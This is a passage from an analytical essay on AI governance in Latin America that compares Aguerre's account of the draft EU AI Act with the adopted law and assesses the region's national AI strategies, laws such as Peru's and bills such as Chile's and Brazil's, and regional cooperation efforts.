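The European Union has gone furthest in turning principles into law, and Aguerre devotes the last part of her chapter to the draft AI Act then under discussion. She traces its emphasis on human dignity to the aftermath of the Second World War. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk, banned the worst and imposed duties on the next level. Aguerre noticed that, awkwardly, the same system can be high-risk when used on one group of people or for one purpose, but not for another. The Act still works this way, but several details of her account do not match the version the EU adopted in 2024.

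| Subject | Aguerre's account of the draft | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal | Also has transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, and separate rules for general-purpose models |
| Social scoring | A ban on scoring such as public authorities carry out in China | The ban also covers private companies |
| Live biometric identification in public places | A ban | The ban covers law enforcement only, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
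| High-risk systems | Yearly audits | Assessment before sale, often by the provider itself, then monitoring; no general yearly audit |
| Impact assessment | Companies that use AI must assess its ethical impact | Public bodies and some companies must assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights |

After the draft appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and extended the ban on social scoring. But these changes do not explain everything, because the draft already allowed exceptions for the police and contained neither a yearly audit nor a general ethical assessment. Aguerre also suggested that the law might prohibit technologies that act on the nervous system. The adopted Act bans harmful manipulation by any technology but does not ban neurotechnology itself.

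The Act's bans have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The amendment also bans "nudification" apps from 2 December 2026. The Act lists systems that help judges interpret facts and law as high-risk, but not tools that only anonymise judgments. The five Latin American reports make much the same distinction, but the Act attaches legal duties to it.

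Aguerre thinks her own region would struggle to enforce those duties. She writes that Latin America may share Europe's outlook on human rights "but without the same regulatory capacities", meaning the staff, expertise, money and legal power a state needs to make and enforce rules. She would like the region to develop these capacities and work out what its own countries need instead of simply adopting Europe's approach.

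Good evidence supports the first half of her claim. At the Uruguayan round table, Juan Pablo Pignataro of the state telecommunications company ANTEL recommended judging AI's risk by how it is used, as the Europeans do. The lawyer Agustina Pérez Comenale wanted to keep the European standard in mind but adapt it to attract foreign companies. Other countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, have also proposed rules for AI. But interest in European law does not by itself show shared values, and Pérez Comenale's reasons were partly commercial.

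There is also good evidence that Latin America lacks capacity, at least as a whole. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a region with no common framework for AI, fragmented institutions, scarce resources and a dependence on foreign technology companies, where binding regional agreements are unlikely. According to the paper, international cooperation on training, incident reporting and a common vocabulary of risks has better prospects in the near term, would cost less than a full inspection system and could help to build one.

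In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. If some of the world's richest states could not prepare in time, a Latin American government that copied the Act would need a longer timetable, a shorter list of duties or both. It would also need inspectors who could examine a court's software and tell the judges to stop using it.

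## National AI strategies and the capacity to carry them out

Inspectors like these take years to hire and train. A government would normally plan for them in a national AI strategy, a document that sets aims and measures for developing, using and regulating AI. At least seven Latin American governments wrote one between 2018 and 2021. Others cite Aguerre as judging that several of these strategies were largely aspirational.

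### Aguerre's texts on AI policy in the region

Aguerre edited *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina y el Caribe. Ética, gobernanza y políticas* (Aguerre, Amunategui and colleagues, 2020), a 257-page collection, and was one of its thirteen contributors. The Universidad de San Andrés published it, and also houses the centre for which she directed the study of courts.

Her slides for an UNCTAD meeting that year, *Data governance for inclusion and development in the digital economy* (Aguerre, 2020), are more about data than AI, but in them she already identifies execution as the region's problem. She divides data governance into protecting data, securing it, and giving people reasons to produce and use it. Seven Latin American countries still had data protection rules pending. On security, she found fragmented approaches and a "lack of policy implementation and enforcement", although awareness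 and capacity had improved much in the previous four years.

In *Strategies, norms, cooperation*, an October 2024 post for a KU Leuven blog on AI law and ethics, Aguerre describes three waves of AI governance in Latin America. Governments first wrote strategies, then turned to risk-based rules influenced by the EU's AI Act, and most recently began to build ways of cooperating. Pomares cites the post in *AI Governance in Latin America*, a 2025 opinion piece for the *Global Solutions Journal*, when calling the first strategies "largely aspirational" in "several cases". Pomares adds that these strategies led to few concrete plans for action.

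### The first strategies

A strategy can be called "aspirational" because the government lacks the money and staff to do what it promises, or because the next government drops it. Both happened in Latin America. *En busca de rumbo* ("in search of a course"), by Scrollini, Cervantes and Mariscal (2021), is the best early record and covers the region country by country. The table combines its account with that of Pomares.

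| Country | First strategy | What became of it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 2018 | The next government abandoned it | A new federal digital agency, announced in October 2024 |
| Colombia | 2019 | Priorities shifted with a change of government | A revised policy in early 2025 |
| Argentina | 2019 | The next government kept it only as a "reference document" | Drafting of a new strategy, announced in late 2024 |
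| Uruguay | 2020 | Survived a change of government | A broader strategy in December 2024 |
| Chile | 2021 | Survived a change of government, with adjustments | A revised strategy in May 2024 |
| Peru | 2021 | Not developed further | Drafting of a new strategy |
| Brazil | 2021 | Work on AI policy continued | A new strategy in July 2024 |

Mexico's strategy did not survive, even though the government had published general principles for AI in federal agencies and a guide to analysing its impact, and a coalition from several sectors had formed around the effort. In Argentina, Scrollini and colleagues found no evidence by late 2021 that anyone was carrying out the plan. Both governments had finished their strategies shortly before leaving office.

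Pomares suggests that long and varied consultations may have helped the Chilean and Uruguayan strategies survive. This is plausible, but Mexico also consulted widely and Argentina used a participatory process, according to Scrollini and colleagues. Bad timing is not a full explanation either, because Chile published its policy in October 2021, less than five months before a new president took office, and the policy lasted. Uruguay did at least have a permanent agency, Agesic, that could continue the work whoever was in government.

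The number of strategies is also hard to determine. Scrollini and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) that listed twelve countries as having one. In their own review, they found that three of the twelve, Costa Rica, Ecuador and Paraguay, had only general digital agendas, and that Mexico no longer had a strategy. Some documents that governments called strategies were lists of broad aims, while others had clear lines of action. The region had no agreed definition of a strategy, so a government could claim to have one without committing to much.

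The three researchers had also helped run a programme of AI projects that used public data. Data quality was the biggest obstacle in most of these projects. Some also ran late and over budget because of contract delays, and several depended heavily on one enthusiastic person who had other duties.

*The Colombian case*, a 2021 study by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio that CETyS financed but Aguerre did not write, describes a Colombian ethical framework with nine principles and eight tools for applying them. One tool is a registry in which public bodies report the algorithms they use and what they are doing to make them comply. Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio call the framework the only policy document in the region with concrete tools of this kind, but their source is Guio's own earlier work. They also acknowledge that Colombia needed to go further in practice.

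Muñoz and colleagues give five reasons why principles so often go no further:

- Nobody agrees on what an ethical AI system is.
- "Black box" systems are hard to examine.
- Policymakers and developers have different priorities.
- Designers learn little about ethics.
- Principles usually come without tools or ways to hold anyone to account.

This is a more useful diagnosis than "aspirational", because a government can act on at least the last two without much money.

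### Uruguay's second strategy

Uruguay is a favourable case for testing whether a Latin American government can carry out an AI strategy. In 2024 it ranked first in Latin America and 25th of 193 countries in the United Nations index of digital government. Its first AI strategy covered only the public sector. By 2021 the government agency Agesic reported, in an assessment of its own work, that the strategy was 70% complete. Javier Barreiro, a former technology director at Agesic who had promoted the strategy, said in 2023 that governance was the unfinished part.

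The government spent much of 2023 consulting on a replacement, with support from UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank. Aguerre attended a meeting of invited experts on 30 June. The official minutes, Agesic's *Mesa de referentes calificados* (2023), list her among the eleven participants as a UNESCO consultant. The rapporteur summarised comments by seven named participants but attributed none to Aguerre, so the minutes do not show whether she influenced the discussion.

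The other experts described limits on Uruguay's capacity. Barreiro warned that a strategy extending beyond digital government would require reviewing Agesic's powers and functions. Gastón Milano, of the software company Genexus, said the country needed money for computing infrastructure, and recalled that public bodies had lacked basic data on people during the pandemic, such as contact details. Aiala Rosá of the Universidad de la República said that roughly 900 students entered its engineering faculty for every 100 who graduated. She also wanted Uruguay to have more control over its tools for developing large models.

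The Government of Uruguay held wider sessions on 28 June and 6 July, where participants criticised the first strategy much as Aguerre later did. Adrián Rosso of the national employment and training institute found it descriptive and general, and wanted specific targets. Ana Tuduri of the civil society group Data Uruguay asked for measurable goals, a responsible body for every measure, openness about funding, and continuity between governments. Gonzalo Arzúa of the social security bank said the first version had been a phase of "evangelisation" for AI and the second should create real capacities.

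Officials from about fifteen public bodies met again on 22 August, and Agesic's *Aportes de la Comunidad IA* (2023) records their proposals with a timetable. One group wanted the government to create or designate an AI regulator within two years. It also asked for a shared platform, since agencies might be buying the same tools without knowing it. The group set a horizon of more than two years for the platform, a training plan with its own budget and the request for money to hire AI staff, so the regulator would start work before there was money to hire specialists for it.

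The Government of Uruguay's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030* meets several of these criticisms. It covers companies as well as the state, and more than 300 people contributed to it. It has ten principles, many of them similar to UNESCO's, and three main areas of work:

- governance, which includes institutions, regulation and international coordination
- capacities, meaning infrastructure, data, cybersecurity and skilled staff
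- sustainable development, which includes research, public administration and the effects of AI on jobs

Uruguay also has arrangements for monitoring progress. Funding remains the weak point, and the government admits that investing in infrastructure and skills is a major challenge for a country with its economy and budget.

Uruguay's government published its AI strategy in December 2024, about three months before the next government took office. The Mexican and Argentine plans had also come out late in a government's term. Uruguay's has fared better so far, since the 2025 Latin American AI Index still lists the country among those with robust strategies.

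### What the newer strategies can pay for

That index, compiled by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, covers 19 countries and largely supports Aguerre. Its *Governance* findings show that nine countries have national strategies, but only a few have updated them, given them a budget or drawn up workable plans. The compilers warn that without such steps, strategies may become "aspirational documents". Seven countries have not yet settled on a strategy. The IDB's count in 2020 was higher, at twelve, probably because the index counts more strictly and not because countries have dropped their strategies.

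The index also shows the limits of the judgement. Its compilers single out Brazil, Chile and Uruguay for long-term visions, coordinating bodies and serious public consultation. However, they judge strategies mainly by features such as a budget, a roadmap and a method of evaluation. These suggest that a government intends to act, but a country could have all of them and still leave most of the work undone. The institution that gave Chile its good result is also Chilean.

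The IDB's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* also describes a significant gap between strategic ambition and the capacity to carry it out, quoting the 2025 index's phrase "mucho plan y poca acción" (much planning and little action). Because the IDB is partly repeating the index, the two sources are not independent evidence of the gap.

Budgets in the second wave vary enormously. Brazil announced about $4 billion over four years, and Colombia $110 million for 2025 to 2030. Pomares compares these with Stargate, the private American venture announced in January 2025 with an initial $100 billion, to show how far behind the region is. The comparison is fair for anyone who hopes to build the largest models, but it is less relevant to the capacity Aguerre writes about, because a team that audits software used in courts or hospitals needs specialists and legal powers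 much more than a data centre. Colombia's budget could pay for many such teams.

### From strategies to laws

Laws are harder to abandon than strategies, and Latin American legislators have proposed many AI laws, but few have passed. Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation* reports that Peru adopted an AI law in 2023 and updated it in 2025, and that El Salvador enacted its own in 2025. Pomares calls Peru's law "minimalist", though the government consulted the public on the detailed rules. Peru also legislated while its 2021 strategy was making no progress, contrary to the expectation that a strategy comes before a law.

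Chile's government introduced a bill in May 2024 that would classify AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The bill sets stricter duties for high-risk uses and includes regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision. Pomares thought it could become law by the end of 2025, but Digital Watch still describes it as under consideration. Lawyers cited by Digital Watch think the European model fits how the region already handles data protection and cybersecurity, but warn that the required documentation, testing and incident reports could strain regulators and small companies.

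Brazil has the region's largest economy and its most closely watched AI bill, PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed the bill after months of debate in which well-known musicians campaigned over copyright, but it then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had been delayed until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the bill was still before the chamber, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

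While Congress was still negotiating Brazil's general AI law, the electoral court, which has a narrow mandate, imposed its own strict requirements on AI for the 2026 campaign. Startupi describes companies trying to adapt to them. The court's action fits Aguerre's account of governance by many centres. It also shows that a country can have considerable regulatory capacity in one institution but very little for AI as a whole.

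Pomares and colleagues at Di Tella University examined the AI bills before Argentina's Congress and found almost nothing on the conditions for developing AI, and little on helping firms adopt it. Legislators also disagreed on whether to write one general law or separate laws on matters such as deepfakes and education. Either approach would leave out much of what a national strategy is supposed to arrange.

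### Dependence, opportunity and cooperation

People who agree that the region has planned more than it has done still disagree about its prospects. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati is among the more hopeful. According to Digital Watch's *AI regulation offers development opportunity for Latin America*, he argues that the region can lead on AI governance because it has a tradition of social rights, growing technology sectors and no legacy systems (old software that is costly to replace).

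The last of these advantages is doubtful for governments. At the Uruguayan consultation, Marcos Israel Cúneo of the national human rights institution said that much public information was still on paper, and Milano said the legal world still relied on PDFs. Paper files have to be digitised before a program can use them, even though they are not legacy systems in the usual sense. Other governments in Latin America presumably have the same problem, since Uruguay's is the most digitally advanced in the region.

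Levy Yeyati does not think national strategies are enough. In Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers*, he argues that companies could exploit differences between national rules by choosing the most convenient country. He therefore favours shared data standards, joint oversight and a Latin American network for AI governance. The policy researcher Maia Levy Daniel focuses on cooperation in Brookings' *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, where she describes the region as going through a "cooperation phase".

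This phase has produced two declarations. Representatives of 20 countries signed the first in Santiago in October 2023, at a meeting organised by Chile's science ministry, UNESCO and CAF, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). (Pomares attributes this declaration to the academic network Khipu, apparently by mistake.) The second followed a ministerial summit in Montevideo in 2024. Signing has required little of governments so far. The Latin American AI Index team notes that nearly all the countries it covers signed the Santiago Declaration, although seven of them still have no strategy.

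The researcher Sebastián Smart puts more weight on structural dependence. If a country's hospitals and courts run on foreign models and rented foreign servers, its government can regulate these systems but has little influence over how suppliers build or price them. Cooperation might give governments more bargaining power, but it would not by itself produce local alternatives. Chile helped launch one attempt at an alternative, Latam-GPT, an open-source language model trained on Latin American data.

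Aguerre's texts share something with all three positions. In her 2020 slides she called the asymmetry between developed countries and the Global South "a central political and economic challenge", because developing countries generate data but do not produce the solutions made from it. Smart has a similar concern. But Aguerre also thought that the spread of AI made data more valuable and so improved the chances for niche products made locally, with Latin American states as "enablers". She left open whether policy could bring such products into global value chains. Pomares similarly argues that the region should concentrate on adopting AI and building applications rather than on creating the underlying models.

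Aguerre differs most clearly from Levy Yeyati on synthetic data. He points to Britain's National Data Library as a model for using such data to give researchers access while protecting privacy. Aguerre, Lenglet and Paraná were more sceptical of synthetic data in their essay on PIX. Aguerre also identifies cooperation as one of the region's three approaches to AI governance, which does not mean she recommends it.

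Governments could start cooperating on technical standards at fairly low cost. The Latin American AI Index team reports that few countries in the region take part in the International Organization for Standardization's AI committee, so specialists from elsewhere write standards that Latin American companies and regulators must later adopt. A few countries could share the cost of sending experts to the committee without waiting for Brazil's Congress to pass its AI bill.
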